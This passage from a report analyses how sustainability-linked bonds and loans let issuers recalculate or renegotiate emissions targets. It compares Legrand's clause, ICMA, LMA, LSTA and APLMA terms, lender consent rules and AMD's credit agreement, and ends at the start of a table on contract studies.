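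Rhys Petheram of Jupiter Asset Management would accept resets "as long as it goes both ways", meaning that the target would also get harder when the issuer sold a high-emitting asset or bought a low-emitting one. He wanted this mechanism in the bond's covenants, the issuer's binding promises to its investors. Legrand's clause covers both purchases and sales, and provides that the company "will" recalculate. But it relies on Legrand to recognize that a sale was material and then toughen its own target. A duty to restate whenever a change exceeds a fixed percentage would be easier to enforce.

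### What ICMA and AFME ask of issuers

In 2022 Nicholas Pfaff, ICMA's head of sustainable finance, told Lewis and Walsh that the association had no formal workstream on KPI flexibility. He considered the subject outside ICMA's role at the time but was willing to hear arguments. By September 2023 ICMA had published recommendations in a Q&A that encourage issuers to explain why they want the option to recalculate, or to set out a policy in explicit, detailed clauses.

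The table compares Legrand's clause with these recommendations and with a stricter kind of clause that Mayer Brown have seen in more recent bonds.

| Term | Legrand's 2021 clause | Stricter clauses described by Mayer Brown | ICMA's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | New methods or data, purchases and sales, organic development | Varies by bond | Any event that the terms describe in reasonable detail |
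| Who decides | Legrand, in good faith | The issuer, in good faith | The issuer, if the terms expressly allow it |
| Materiality test | "Significant" or "material", with no figure | Varies by bond | The issuer's own figure where feasible, with 5% as an example |
| Equal ambition | No express requirement | New KPIs and targets must be as material and ambitious as before | New targets should be no less ambitious than the original ones |
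| Outside check | Second party opinion provider and SBTi | An external party verifies that ambition is equal | An external review, such as an updated second party opinion |
| Notice | Through the paying agent, with no minimum period | Appropriate disclosure to bondholders | Appropriate disclosure, as seen in existing bonds |

The stricter clauses still leave the decision with the issuer. Their main advantage is that the outside reviewer must assess whether the new target is as ambitious as the old one. Under Legrand's clause, the reviewer could truthfully confirm its earlier opinion even if the target had become somewhat easier.

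ICMA recommends an external review and lists several points that the reviewer might confirm, including equal ambition, consistency with the issuer's strategy and alignment with SBTi's methods. Because the list joins these points with "and/or", an issuer could plausibly claim to have followed the guidance even if the reviewer never compared the old and new targets.

ICMA gives 5% as an example of a material effect on the initial level of a baseline, KPI or target, whereas SBTi's 5% test applies to each scope of base-year emissions. A clause that refers only to "a 5% change" could leave the parties arguing about which figure has to change. ICMA encourages issuers to set their own threshold for mandatory recalculation, which would partly meet Petheram's demand. It does not propose one threshold for the whole market because KPIs differ too much.

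ICMA also expects issuers to disclose each year how acquisitions and disposals have affected the KPI. This would provide part of the tracing that Calvi wanted, though not necessarily a full set of figures on the old basis. ICMA advises issuers to consider whether they also need to file information with securities regulators, because a change in a bond's characteristics could affect its price. The guidance does not recommend compensation for bondholders or a vote on material resets.

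ICMA's *Sustainability-Linked Bond Principles* are more general. They treat definitions of KPIs and targets, including calculation methods, as a necessary part of the bond documents. Issuers should also disclose, where relevant, when they will recalculate baselines. They "may" consider including wording for large acquisitions or extreme events, such as drastic regulatory changes, but this is optional. An issuer can therefore follow the Principles without a recalculation policy.

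The 2024 edition of the Principles is still current. ICMA has since updated *The Principles Guidance Handbook* (2026), which contains the questions and answers. The changes listed for the June 2026 edition concern a new label for climate transition bonds and examples for social bonds, not recalculation.

AFME's guidelines for high-yield bonds (those from companies with weaker credit ratings) add very little. The guidelines, *Recommended ESG Disclosure and Diligence Practices for the European High Yield Market* (2026), call for "appropriate disclosure of any 'recalculation policy' in the offering documentation" but do not explain what such a policy should contain or what disclosure would be appropriate.

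The same document has a more useful model questionnaire for the banks selling a bond. They can ask how the issuer calculates and recalculates its KPIs and targets, whether the bond's terms match the issuer's framework, and whether the issuer knows of any change in the law or in the group's business or structure that might materially affect the targets. The last question could reveal a planned acquisition or sale of a business before investors buy the bond. The questions are voluntary, though, and cover only what the issuer knows when the bond is sold.

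### The EU's review

EU rules currently rely mainly on disclosure. When France's financial markets regulator approved Legrand's prospectus, it checked that the document was complete, comprehensible and consistent, and stated that it was not endorsing the quality of the bonds. A clause that gives the issuer wide discretion can pass this check if the prospectus describes it clearly.

The European Green Bond Standard, a voluntary EU standard in force since December 2024, includes optional disclosure templates for sustainability-linked bonds with environmental objectives, as AFME explains. It also created a system for registering and supervising external reviewers. Its main requirements cover how issuers spend the proceeds of green bonds, so they would not determine when the issuer of a sustainability-linked bond may change a target.

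The European Commission has until 21 December 2026 to report on whether the EU should regulate sustainability-linked bonds. Rules on recalculation could require a numerical threshold, an independent comparison of the old and new targets, and continued reporting on the old basis. Any rules the Commission proposed would still need to pass through the EU's legislative process, and they might not apply to existing bonds.

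## How loan agreements reopen targets after signing

Legrand could change its bond targets without a vote because its bondholders had agreed in advance. A company usually has to negotiate with its lenders to change the targets in a sustainability-linked loan. By 2023 most of these loans provided for such changes, according to Slaughter and May.

The LMA publishes model clauses that borrowers and banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa adapt to their own agreements. It issued its first set for sustainability-linked loans in May 2023 and a revised set on 18 August 2026, according to its *Alerts Archive*. Only LMA members can download the text, but law firms have quoted and summarized much of it. Existing loans keep their old wording unless the parties amend them, so the 2023 version still matters.

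### From the trigger to the deadline

The process starts with a Sustainability Amendment Event, the LMA's term for an event that obliges the borrower and its lenders to renegotiate KPIs or targets. Suppose a cement maker with a €500 million loan buys a competitor, and the purchase is large enough to affect its emissions target. Slaughter and May's commentary on the 2023 form sets out what happens next:

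1. The borrower notifies the agent as soon as reasonably practicable, and within a set number of business days of the purchase. It also proposes amendments.
2. The borrower negotiates in good faith with the agent, which acts on the instructions of an agreed share of the lenders.
3. If the two sides have not agreed within a set number of business days of the purchase, a Declassification Event occurs.
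4. An agreed share of the lenders may then direct the agent to declassify the loan, which ends both its sustainability-linked label and its margin adjustment.

The deadline runs from the purchase, not from the borrower's notice. If a contract allowed 10 business days for the notice and 40 for an agreement, a borrower that used all 10 would leave 30 for talks. The borrower also makes the first proposal, so the lenders start from its figures.

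The parties must look for amendments that eliminate, accommodate or otherwise take into account the effect of the event. Eliminating the effect of the purchase would mean restating the baseline and keeping the 30% cut. "Taking into account" is looser and could also allow a reset to 20%. A lender that wants the FMSB's standard of equal ambition should have it written into the clause.

The process relies heavily on the borrower's honesty, because the agent has no duty to find out whether an amendment event has occurred. Lenders can reasonably request information to check that the borrower is complying, but they would first need a reason to ask. A borrower that fails to give notice breaches the agreement's sustainability provisions. RDJ's *Sustainability-linked Lending Gets Sharper Teeth* (2026), an Irish law firm's account of the revised form, explains that such a breach usually raises the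 margin to the highest level the sustainability terms allow. The increase takes effect a set number of days after the agent learns of the breach, so a borrower pays nothing extra if nobody notices the omission.

Such a breach is not an event of default, which could allow the lenders to demand early repayment. According to Environmental Finance (2023), LMA members originally asked for the breach to be an event of default, subject to a grace period, but the LMA left this out because it did not think the provision reflected the market.

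### Who reports a change of method

A company can hardly hide a large acquisition from its banks, but the banks could much more easily miss a switch to a different emission factor. The two versions of the form treat such a switch differently.

Under the 2023 form, the external verifier could help start the talks. A qualification or other issue in its verification report could trigger an amendment event if it could reasonably be expected to affect a KPI or target. Chambers' *Model provisions for sustainability linked loans* adds that the report should highlight any change in the calculation method, and that such a change would trigger an amendment event. If the cement maker adopted a lower emission factor, it could have to negotiate once the verifier reported the change.

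The 2026 form refers instead to "notification of any change" to a KPI or to its calculation method, baseline or target. Pinsent Masons' *Sustainability-linked loans provisions updated by the LMA* quotes this trigger, but the quoted wording doesn't say who gives the notification. It is most likely the borrower, which calculates the KPI and already had to report amendment events under the 2023 form. RDJ also describes the trigger as covering "proposed changes", and a verifier would have no reason to propose any. Lenders could remove the doubt by naming the borrower in the clause and letting the verifier or any lender give notice too.

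The verifier therefore seems to have a smaller role in starting negotiations. Its role in checking results is now clearer, because the new form specifies what the verification report must address, including the level of assurance. According to a law firm briefing republished on Mondaq, borrowers can also meet the requirements with existing documents, such as an annual sustainability report, which avoids paying for the same work twice. But lenders should check that the annual report uses the loan's baseline, since accounting guidance may discourage a restatement that the loan requires.

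The LMA's *Guidance on Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles* (2025) requires borrowers to report at least once a year and recommends that they confirm their calculation method has not changed. A false confirmation would probably count as a misrepresentation, which also raises the margin once the agent knows about it.

Like the LMA's Principles, the Guidance sets a lighter check for material changes to the method or target than for reported results. It only encourages borrowers to ask for an external assessment of such changes, so lenders may have to judge the new method themselves. Lenders also have little recourse against the verifier if its report is wrong because, according to Slaughter and May, they do not normally obtain a legal right to rely on it.

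The LMA updated the Guidance on 3 November 2026. Its announcement mentions new advice on loans that support a borrower's decarbonization, but no change to the passages on amendments or external review.

Some changes of method can take effect under a loan without negotiation. The 2023 form measures KPIs against named outside standards, including later versions that are no less stringent in any material respect. If a loan named the GHG Protocol's Corporate Standard, the rules for restating the baseline could change when the Protocol published its revision. But the parties might disagree about whether the revision was less stringent. The current draft has a stricter threshold for restatement than the 2004 standard, but it allows a company to restate only one scope.

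A separate procedure applies when a reported figure is wrong. The borrower must send the agent a corrected certificate as soon as it becomes aware of the mistake, and must pay the lenders any extra margin it owes. The error is not a breach, so an honest borrower's only reason to hide it is the extra margin.

### What counts as material

The 2026 triggers apply only if the event can reasonably be expected to materially affect a KPI or target, or if the parties are replacing a KPI entirely. The LMA, quoted by Pinsent Masons, says the clause exists to keep the loan viable as a sustainability-linked product and does not let the parties reopen its targets at their discretion.

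The materiality test keeps out trivial proposals more effectively than self-serving ones, because it measures the size of an effect but not the reason for it. Suppose the cement maker realizes in 2029 that it will miss its target and proposes lowering the required cut from 30% to 20%. That would clearly have a material effect. If RDJ is right that a proposed change can be a trigger, the borrower's own request would oblige the lenders to negotiate. They could refuse the easier target, but the talks would then have failed.

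Some agreements define materiality by a financial measure, such as a percentage of turnover. This is easy to apply but can miss the deals that most affect emissions. Suppose the large cement maker whose emissions fell from 10.0 to 7.4 Mt sells an old plant that emitted 1.0 Mt in both years but brought in only 3% of turnover. The sale would not trigger talks under a 5% turnover threshold, but against the old baseline it would increase the company's emissions cut from 26% to 36%, well past its 30% target. A test based on the KPI would work better, and the parties could still use turnover as an additional trigger.

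Neither version's standard triggers include a target that has become too easy, although Slaughter and May give this as one reason for having an amendments clause. Another is that the borrower may no longer have the data to report a KPI. Lenders who want to raise an easy target would have to negotiate an extra trigger before signing. Borrowers may resist, and the firm suggests they cite the LMA's guidance, whose examples are large acquisitions, extreme events and drastic changes in regulation.

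RDJ mentions two triggers that parties can add: a change in the law that materially affects the KPI, and a change in the borrower's own sustainability strategy. The second would help lenders if the borrower became more ambitious. It would also let a borrower reopen its loan by abandoning a climate plan, unless the clause applied only when the new strategy was more demanding.

### A floor that can move

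When a borrower uses its public climate targets in a loan, as many do, the Guidance considers it best practice to provide for updates, so that the loan's targets are not less ambitious than those the borrower has publicly announced "from time to time". The phrase is meant to cover targets that the borrower raises after signing. If the cement maker raised its public target from 30% to 35%, its loan target should rise as well.

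But the company could also lower its public target to 20%. Read literally, the Guidance would then set a floor of 20%, because that would be the company's most recently announced target. The loan's target would not fall automatically, since the Guidance sets only a minimum and the lenders could insist on keeping 35%. But they would have lost one argument for doing so, and the borrower could say that a 20% target still followed best practice.

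Other parts of the Guidance would help the lenders resist. Targets taken from public announcements must remain ambitious throughout the loan, and they should not fall below the borrower's past performance without a plausible explanation. They should also go beyond what the law requires, although this test also becomes easier to meet if a government relaxes its rules. None of these tests would necessarily rule out 20%. A company that had already cut emissions by 15% could describe 20% as an improvement on its past performance.

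The contract's wording matters more than the Guidance. If a clause sets the loan target equal to the borrower's current public target, the borrower could weaken the loan target without the lenders' consent by announcing a weaker public one. If the clause instead uses the most ambitious target announced since signing, the loan target could only become more ambitious. That could discourage companies from announcing ambitious targets, but the financial stakes are probably too small for this to happen often.

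### Targets that do not exist at signing

A borrower may have targets for the first years of a loan but not the later ones, because its strategy does not extend that far or it lacks the necessary data. The Guidance allows such a loan to be labelled sustainability-linked. The 2026 form adds an optional procedure in which the borrower proposes the missing targets after signing and the parties agree on them by a longstop date. The contract specifies whether all lenders or only a majority must consent.

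Under the Guidance, a loan should lose its label if the later targets are never set. The model clause is weaker: it makes this failure an optional declassification trigger and leaves the final decision to the lenders. A borrower could therefore collect discounts in the easier years and avoid the harder targets. For example, it might meet modest targets in the first two years of a five-year, €500 million loan and receive a discount of 5 basis points, or €250,000 a year. If it then rejected every serious target for the last three years, it would lose future discounts after declassification, but it would keep the €500,000 already saved and face no premium. The parties could prevent this by including default targets for the later years, which would apply if they had not agreed on others by the longstop date.

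A sleeping loan goes further by providing for sustainability terms but letting the parties set all the KPIs and targets after signing. Hogan Lovells' *SLLs* gives the example of a company that borrows to fund an acquisition and may have to sign before there is time to choose suitable KPIs.

The LMA has become more accepting of sleeping loans, which are signed before their KPIs are set. Its February 2023 guidance reserved them for exceptional circumstances and required all lenders to approve, according to TLT's *LMA sustainability linked loan precedent drafting*. The model clauses that followed in May did not provide for them. The 2025 Guidance permits them "in certain circumstances" and recommends, but does not require, every lender's affirmative consent. Where that is impracticable, the parties may agree on a lower threshold. The borrower must still explain why it cannot set KPIs before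 signing, disclose its existing sustainability strategy and agree to a deadline, which should be no more than 12 months after the loan begins.

The 2026 form provides two ways to document a sleeping loan. In the short form, the parties agree on the sustainability clauses and the targets after signing. In the full form, they include the clauses at signing and activate them with a notice once they have chosen the KPIs and targets. The full form seems safer for lenders, because they settle the rules on reporting, breaches and amendments before they commit their money. With the short form, the borrower can bargain over all of these rules when it already has its loan.

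The main concern with sleeping loans is publicity. Pippa Whitmore of Pinsent Masons says a borrower could announce such a loan as sustainable before its KPIs and targets have been set. The FCA expects sustainability claims to be fair, clear and not misleading. Under the Guidance, a loan without KPIs and targets is not sustainability-linked, and nobody should describe it as such. Hogan Lovells says banks should not count a sleeping loan towards their own sustainability goals until its sustainability terms take effect.

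Whitmore thinks the new drafting will make sleeping loans, which are signed before their targets are set, more rigorous, and a standard deadline for agreeing the targets should help. Missing the deadline has little financial effect, though, because a loan that has never had a target has no margin adjustment to lose. Pinsent Masons describe failure to agree targets by the longstop date as a declassification event. A company that had already announced a "sustainability-linked" facility would then have an ordinary loan, but it would already have received the publicity.

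### When failed talks help the borrower

Declassification is the most serious sanction in the LMA form, but it can save a borrower money. Suppose the cement maker has drawn its whole €500 million loan, and its margin falls by 5 basis points if it meets its targets and rises by 5 if it misses them, a change of €250,000 a year either way. After declassification the company pays the ordinary margin, with no discount or premium, so it saves €250,000 a year if it would otherwise have missed its targets.

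If *p* is the probability that the company will miss its targets, then:

expected annual cost of keeping the targets = €250,000 × *p* − €250,000 × (1 − *p*) = €250,000 × (2*p* − 1)

With an 80% chance of missing the target, the company's expected cost is €150,000 a year, or €450,000 over three years, which declassification would reduce to zero. With a 20% chance of missing, the company expects to save €150,000 a year and would lose that saving if the talks failed. If a loan has equal adjustments in each direction, declassification therefore benefits a borrower that is more likely to miss the target than meet it. If the loan offers only a discount, declassification never benefits the borrower, because there is no premium to avoid. Norton Rose Fulbright's *What do you need to know about the new LMA drafting* calls a discount-only arrangement a one-way ratchet.

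The borrower cannot refuse to negotiate without consequence, because the amendment clause is one of the sustainability provisions and breaching it usually triggers the highest margin. But the borrower can negotiate in good faith without accepting the lenders' terms. It could therefore propose an easier target, defend it with plausible technical arguments and wait for the deadline. Lenders would struggle to tell this from an honest disagreement, particularly after a complicated acquisition.

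RDJ emphasizes that a borrower cannot declassify its own loan under the form. The lenders must vote to declassify it, by the majority the contract specifies, and the margin adjustment continues until they do. They could refuse, keep the old targets in force and collect the premium when the borrower misses them.

That option would expose the banks to accusations of greenwashing, because the loan would keep its sustainability-linked label after the two sides had failed to agree on suitable targets. Norton Rose Fulbright regard protection from this risk as the most important effect of declassification. The premium would be little compensation. If ten banks shared the loan equally, each would receive €25,000 a year.

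Banks also have reasons to keep the label, which may help the borrower even more. According to Hogan Lovells, the FCA warned in its 2023 letter that lenders might accept weak targets to win business, especially if they rewarded staff for the volume of sustainable lending. A borrower could get an easier target from such a lender by threatening to let the talks fail, and would then have a discount as well as a label.

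The main drawback of declassification for borrowers is the risk to their reputation. Slaughter and May note that if a company has announced a sustainability-linked loan, declassification might require it to make a further disclosure, which could affect its share price. Borrowers therefore often resist declassification clauses, and the firm advises them to ask for a unanimous vote, though a company that expected to miss its targets would prefer a simple majority.

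The reputational damage is probably small for a company that never publicized its loan. The LMA form does not require the borrower to announce the declassification or delete earlier references to the label. It only forbids the borrower's group from calling the loan sustainability-linked from then on. That ban is unusually strict, since breaking it can be an event of default, but it is easy to obey. Even large listed companies may not be very worried. Ford and several other US borrowers chose to remove sustainability-linked pricing from their loans in 2025 and 2026, although the political climate there may have made this easier than in Europe.

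Some lenders have proposed charging the highest margin after declassification instead of the ordinary one. The cement maker would then pay €250,000 a year after failed talks, the same as if it missed every target, so it could not gain by stalling. Borrowers object that a loan without the label should not keep a sustainability premium. In August 2023, Slaughter and May found that most agreements ended the margin adjustment after declassification.

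The highest margin would create another problem, because lenders would earn more if the talks failed. After an acquisition, they could reject a fair restatement of the baseline, vote to declassify the loan and collect the premium until maturity. An independent expert could address both problems by restating the baseline under rules fixed at signing. The required percentage cut would stay the same, and neither side could profit from delay. This would work for acquisitions and sales, but less well for replacing a KPI, since fixed rules could not specify the new one in advance.

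### The American and Asia-Pacific forms

The LMA wrote the Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles with the Loan Syndications and Trading Association (LSTA), which publishes model documents for the US market, and the Asia Pacific Loan Market Association (APLMA). The three associations' contract wording still differs a good deal. The table compares the LMA's 2026 form with the LSTA's February 2023 guidance and the APLMA's September 2022 term sheet, which the APLMA updated in July 2024. The details of the LSTA and APLMA documents come mainly from Hogan Lovells.

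| Term | LMA (2026) | LSTA (2023) | APLMA (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested triggers | Purchases, sales and mergers; notified changes to a KPI, method, baseline or target | Purchases, sales and changes in the law | Purchases, sales and mergers; changes of method; missing or false certificates; unsuitable or unambitious targets; loss of alignment with the Principles |
| If talks fail | Lenders may vote to declassify | Optional temporary premium, then automatic loss of the label | Lenders may vote to declassify |
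| Who must stop using the label | The borrower's group | The borrower's group and the lenders | The borrower's group, which must also remove past references; lenders optional |
| Sleeping loans | Two model versions | Model wording, with a suggested limit of 12 months | No wording |

The LSTA puts its amendment clause in a footnote and says that changing KPIs and targets should not become standard practice without an event such as an acquisition or a new regulation. After such an event, either the borrower or the Required Lenders, who hold more than half of the commitments, can ask to negotiate. The example gives them 30 days to agree. If they don't, the normal margin adjustment stops, and the parties can specify a premium that applies for a limited number of days. If they agree within that period, the adjustment resumes. If not, the premium also ends, and no party may call the loan sustainability-linked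 without the others' written consent.

The temporary premium makes stalling only slightly more expensive than it is under the LMA form. A premium of 5 basis points for 90 days would cost the cement maker about €62,500. If it were certain to miss its targets for the next three years, stalling would still save it almost €690,000 of the €750,000 it would otherwise pay. The LSTA's example also removes the lenders' vote. The loan loses its label automatically when the period expires, and lenders cannot choose to keep the original targets. A borrower determined to escape a premium would therefore probably do better under the LSTA's example than under the LMA's form.

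The APLMA's list of triggers is the broadest of the three and the only one that expressly includes targets that lack ambition. This gives lenders a way to reopen a target that the borrower has already passed. Lenders could also credibly threaten to declassify the loan, because a borrower that comfortably meets its targets every year would lose its discount. The APLMA's separate list of declassification events includes misrepresentation and, optionally, a serious environmental or social controversy, which the parties can define. RDJ reports that some loans on the LMA model to higher-risk industries now have a similar trigger, which lets lenders discuss declassification without first going through the amendment process. But a longer list of triggers also gives a borrower that is about to miss its targets more ways to avoid the premium.

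## Whose consent a change needs

Depending on the contract, a borrower that reopens its targets needs approval for the new ones from every lender, a majority of lenders or a single bank chosen by the borrower. Some bond issuers need nobody's approval. Contracts also differ in how they treat lenders that never reply, which can matter more than the percentage required for approval.

### Consent rules in loans

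The strictest rule requires every lender to approve, so a bank with 1% of the loan can block a change. For sleeping loans, the LMA's 2025 Guidance recommends "affirmative" consent of this kind, which means that a lender that does not reply has not agreed. Any lower threshold should suit the size of the syndicate, the nature of the change and whether it affects pricing. The Guidance does not recommend a threshold for changing targets already in force, although lowering a good target can do as much harm as setting a weak one.

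Some changes need consent from the Majority Lenders, which in English-law loans usually means lenders with more than two-thirds of the commitments (the amounts that each has promised to lend). If ten banks have equal shares, seven must agree. The LMA lets the parties choose whether to require consent from all lenders or only the Majority Lenders. Arthur Cox (2023), an Irish law firm, reported that the first model clauses offered both options because the market had not settled on either. Later that year, Slaughter and May found that the parties to several recent deals had chosen Majority Lenders, which borrowers generally prefer. According to the briefing on Mondaq, the 2026 form still leaves the choice open for targets that the parties set for later years.

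US loans usually require consent from the Required Lenders, who hold more than 50% of the commitments, which means at least six of the ten equal banks. Many US agreements also use negative consent for some changes. The borrower and a sustainability agent (the US equivalent of a sustainability coordinator) agree on a change, and it takes effect unless enough lenders object by a deadline. The loosest rule lets the company make the change alone, as Legrand could under its bond terms.

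### Bondholder votes

A bond issuer that has no right to make a change alone must usually win a bondholder vote. Under English-law terms, most changes need an extraordinary resolution, which takes 75% of the votes cast. The meeting also needs a quorum, commonly holders of more than half the bonds by value. If turnout is just above that level, holders of about 38% of the bonds can bind everyone else. If too few attend, the issuer can call a second meeting, which often has no minimum turnout.

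A cut in the interest rate usually needs the same 75% vote but a larger quorum, often 75% of the bonds at the first meeting and 25% at the second. Holders of about 19% of the bonds could therefore approve a cut at a poorly attended second meeting. In US bonds, holders of a majority by value can usually change most terms, but lowering the interest rate requires the consent of each affected holder.

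Trustees of English-law bonds can often approve a change without a bondholder vote if it corrects an obvious error or would not materially harm the bondholders. An issuer might try this for a small baseline correction, but the trustee would probably be reluctant to judge emissions data and might ask for an expert opinion or a vote.

### Several rules in one loan

The US chip designer AMD had a $3 billion revolving credit facility with different consent rules for different changes. Under AMD's *Credit Agreement* (2022), the interest rate fell by 0.05 percentage points if the company met its emissions target, rose by the same amount if it fell short of a lower threshold, and stayed the same in between. The fee on undrawn money could move by 0.01 percentage points.

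AMD's baseline did not include emissions from Xilinx, a chip company it had recently bought. The agreement allowed AMD to restate the baseline once to include them, using negative consent. The amendment would take effect "at 5:00 p.m. on the fifth Business Day" after the agent posted it to the lenders, unless the Required Lenders objected in writing. AMD also needed the consent of its sustainability structuring agent, Wells Fargo Securities, which could not unreasonably refuse.

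This was a fairly safe use of negative consent. It covered one known acquisition, and until the restatement took effect AMD had to leave Xilinx out of both its annual results and its baseline, so the two figures would cover the same operations whatever the lenders did. But AMD could choose whether and when to restate, so it could have included Xilinx to improve its result if Xilinx had cut its emissions by more than AMD had, and left it out if Xilinx had cut them by less.

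For later acquisitions and sales, the Required Lenders had to affirmatively approve any new target but had no vote on removing the old one. If AMD and Wells Fargo Securities reasonably concluded that a deal had made a target inapplicable, they only had to report this to the lenders. AMD would then omit the KPI from its annual pricing certificate, so the interest rate would probably not be adjusted. A borrower expecting to miss its target could therefore avoid the premium if it had made a suitable acquisition and the structuring agent agreed.

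The Required Lenders also had to approve any additional KPI. Because the total adjustment could not exceed 0.05 points, a new KPI might reduce the weight of the emissions target. If two KPIs shared the adjustment equally, missing the emissions target would cost AMD half as much as before.

When AMD extended the loan, it could agree on new targets with a majority of the continuing and new lenders. Those targets would apply only after the old maturity date, so lenders that declined to extend could not lose from them. AMD replaced the agreement with a $5 billion facility on 14 May 2026 (AMD, 2026).

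Wells Fargo Securities was not an independent check on these changes. Its affiliate Wells Fargo Bank was the loan's agent and one of its lenders, and under the agreement neither firm was responsible for reviewing AMD's calculations. According to King & Spalding's *ESG and Sustainability-Linked Provisions in US Credit Agreements*, clauses that let the parties add sustainability terms after signing typically free the coordinator from any duty to assess or monitor the KPIs.

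Some borrowers can use negative consent much more widely than AMD could. *Common use of ESG Amendment Clause in Contracts*, from Law Insider's library of contract wording, reproduces a clause from the credit agreements of Koppers, a US maker of wood treatment products. The clause lets Koppers and its sustainability agents introduce KPIs after signing and later modify the terms that link them to the price. In both cases the lenders have five business days to object. Later changes must not take the price below the agreed range, but the clause does not expressly require new targets to be as ambitious as the old ones.

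### How silence can decide a vote

Suppose the cement maker asks its lenders to lower its required emissions cut from 30% to 20%. Lenders with 15% of the commitments vote in favor, those with 40% vote against, and those with 45% do not reply. The table shows the result under each voting rule, including the usual one for an English-law bond.

| Rule | What the change needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
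| Every lender | 100% in favor | Fails |
| Majority Lenders | More than two-thirds in favor | Fails |
| Bondholder vote | 75% of votes cast, with a turnout above 50% | Fails, with 27% of votes cast |
| Required Lenders | More than 50% in favor | Fails |
| Negative consent | No more than 50% against | Passes |
| Issuer alone | No vote | Passes |

The Required Lenders rule and negative consent both use a threshold of 50%, but they give opposite results. Let *f* be the share in favor, *a* the share against and *s* the share that stays silent, so that *f* + *a* + *s* = 100%. Then:

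affirmative majority: the change passes if *f* > 50%

negative consent: the change passes if *a* ≤ 50%, or equivalently if *f* + *s* ≥ 50%

Under negative consent, every silent lender counts as a supporter. The change passes if lenders with half the commitments say nothing, even if all the others object.

Leaving silent lenders out of the count has a much smaller effect. Many English-law loans do this through a "snooze you lose" clause, which excludes lenders that miss a deadline. In the cement maker's vote, the lenders in favor would hold 15 of the remaining 55 percentage points, or 27%, and the change would still fail.

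A lender may stay silent without accepting the change. Five business days is a short time for a bank if both its sustainability specialists and its credit committee must review the proposal. The bank may also gain little from the review. A lender with 5% of AMD's facility had committed $150 million, so the 0.05-point adjustment was worth $75,000 a year to it if AMD borrowed the full amount. If AMD borrowed nothing, the fee adjustment was worth $15,000 a year.

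Negative consent works best for changes that require little judgment, such as restating a baseline under fixed rules. For other changes, the contract could give lenders more time to object or let a smaller group of them block the change. If objections from one-third of the lenders had been enough to force an affirmative vote, the cement maker's proposal for an easier target would have failed.

### Whether an easier target is a cut in margin

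Loan agreements normally require every lender, or at least every affected lender, to approve a cut in the margin. An easier target can cost the lenders just as much. In the earlier example of the cement maker's €500 million loan, a reset that reduced the chance of a miss from 80% to 20% would turn the company's expected cost of €150,000 a year into an expected saving of the same amount. The €300,000 difference equals a margin cut of 0.06 percentage points. The company would need every lender's approval for that margin cut, but perhaps only a majority's for the reset.

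The main argument for treating a reset differently from a cut in margin is that lenders accept a range of prices when they sign. A reset affects where in that range the price is likely to fall, but not the range itself. Fair restatements can affect the price too, as when the large cement maker's restatement after an acquisition turned a clear miss into a pass. If a restatement like that counted as a cut in margin, any lender could block a legitimate correction.

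US agreements often require all lenders to approve a change only if it takes the price outside an agreed range. In the clauses King & Spalding describes, the Required Lenders can approve any other change. AMD's agreement expressly exempted rate changes under its sustainability provisions from the rule that each adversely affected lender must approve a lower interest rate. The agreed range limits what an outvoted lender can lose. A reset could cost a lender with 5% of AMD's facility at most 0.10 percentage points, the difference between the premium and the discount, or $150,000 a year on a fully drawn loan.

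An English-law loan without such an exemption could lead to a dispute. The borrower would argue that the margin and its adjustments had not changed, and a dissenting lender would reply that it would receive less money.

A better consent threshold would depend on how much effort the target requires of the borrower. A majority could approve a restatement that kept the 30% cut, but lowering it to 20% would need the consent of every affected lender, as a reduction in margin does. Some changes, such as replacing a KPI, would be hard to classify, so the contract could require an external reviewer to compare the old and new targets before the lenders vote.

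### The case for low thresholds, and what lenders want

The main argument for a low threshold is that it stops one lender from holding up a sensible change. A lender may lack the staff to review the proposal, or it may want a fee or other business in return for its consent. The risk grows quickly with the size of the syndicate. If each lender independently has a 97% chance of approving in time, the chance that all of them do is 74% in a syndicate of ten and 54% in a syndicate of 20. Delay can be costly if the amendment clause has a deadline.

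Many borrowers can force a lone holdout to sell its share of the loan to a willing lender. AMD's agreement calls the holdout a "Non-Consenting Lender", meaning one that withholds approval after the Required Lenders have agreed to a change that needs the consent of all lenders or all affected lenders. This power makes a unanimity requirement more practical, but it also weakens the veto of a lender that has a good reason to object.

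A majority vote protects the target only if most lenders want to protect it. Many would rather keep the loan's label, and approving an easier target costs them little. If ten banks share the cement maker's loan equally, replacing a guaranteed premium with a guaranteed discount costs each of them €50,000 a year. At a margin of 1.5%, each would still earn €750,000 a year from the loan, plus whatever it makes from the company's other business.

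The bank that knows the targets best may also be the most reluctant to see the loan lose its sustainability-linked label. Slaughter and May explain that the borrower typically chooses its sustainability coordinator from its lead or relationship banks, which want the role mainly for their reputation and rarely for the fees. Such a bank might resist an obviously weak target but accept a slightly weak one to avoid the embarrassment of declassification. Credit agreements of the car-parts maker Gentherm, also reproduced by Law Insider, require consent from each lender that helped arrange the loan, as well as the Required Lenders, before the company can add KPIs. This gives the best-informed banks a veto, but they may have the strongest interest in agreeing. The LMA's Guidance warns that the coordinator owes no duties to the other lenders, which must each assess the KPIs and targets for themselves.

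Slaughter and May note that lenders' internal policies differ, so one may consider a loan sustainability-linked when another does not. If a change needs unanimous consent, the strictest bank in the syndicate can hold the others to its standard. The others can outvote it if a change needs only a majority, leaving it with a loan whose label it doubts. That bank could stop counting the loan towards its own goals, but the borrower could still call it sustainability-linked.

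Bondholders have a stronger financial reason to refuse an easier target, because they receive the step-up if the issuer misses and usually have no other business with the company to protect. But an issuer can offer them a fee for their consent. In the earlier example of a €500 million bond, missing the target would cost the cement maker €5 million. Investors who saw a 40% chance of a miss would value the step-up at €2 million, so they would gain by accepting a fee of €2.5 million. If the company already knew it would miss, paying that fee would save it €2.5 million.

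Raising the consent threshold would not help if every lender preferred to keep the label. A mandatory external review would be more useful, provided a majority could not waive it. AMD's agreement similarly protected its voting rules by requiring the consent of each adversely affected lender to change them.

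## What studies of many contracts show

The clauses described so far come from individual contracts and model forms. Reviews of larger samples give some idea of how common such clauses are, at least in Europe, but much less information about how companies have used them. Economists' research on how often and why borrowers and lenders renegotiate ordinary corporate loans helps here.

### How common change clauses are

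Reorg, a firm that analyzes debt documents for investors, reviewed European leveraged loans, which go to companies that already have a lot of debt (Reorg, 2023), and later that year reviewed high-yield bonds (Reorg, 2023). InvestmentNews' *ESG-linked bonds add clauses that let them escape financial penalties* (2023) summarizes a study of a wider group of bonds by BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research arm. Law firm CMS's guide *Sustainability KPIs in finance transactions* (2025) has the most recent sample.

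| Review | Contracts | Dates | Clauses for changing KPIs or targets |
|---|---|---|---|
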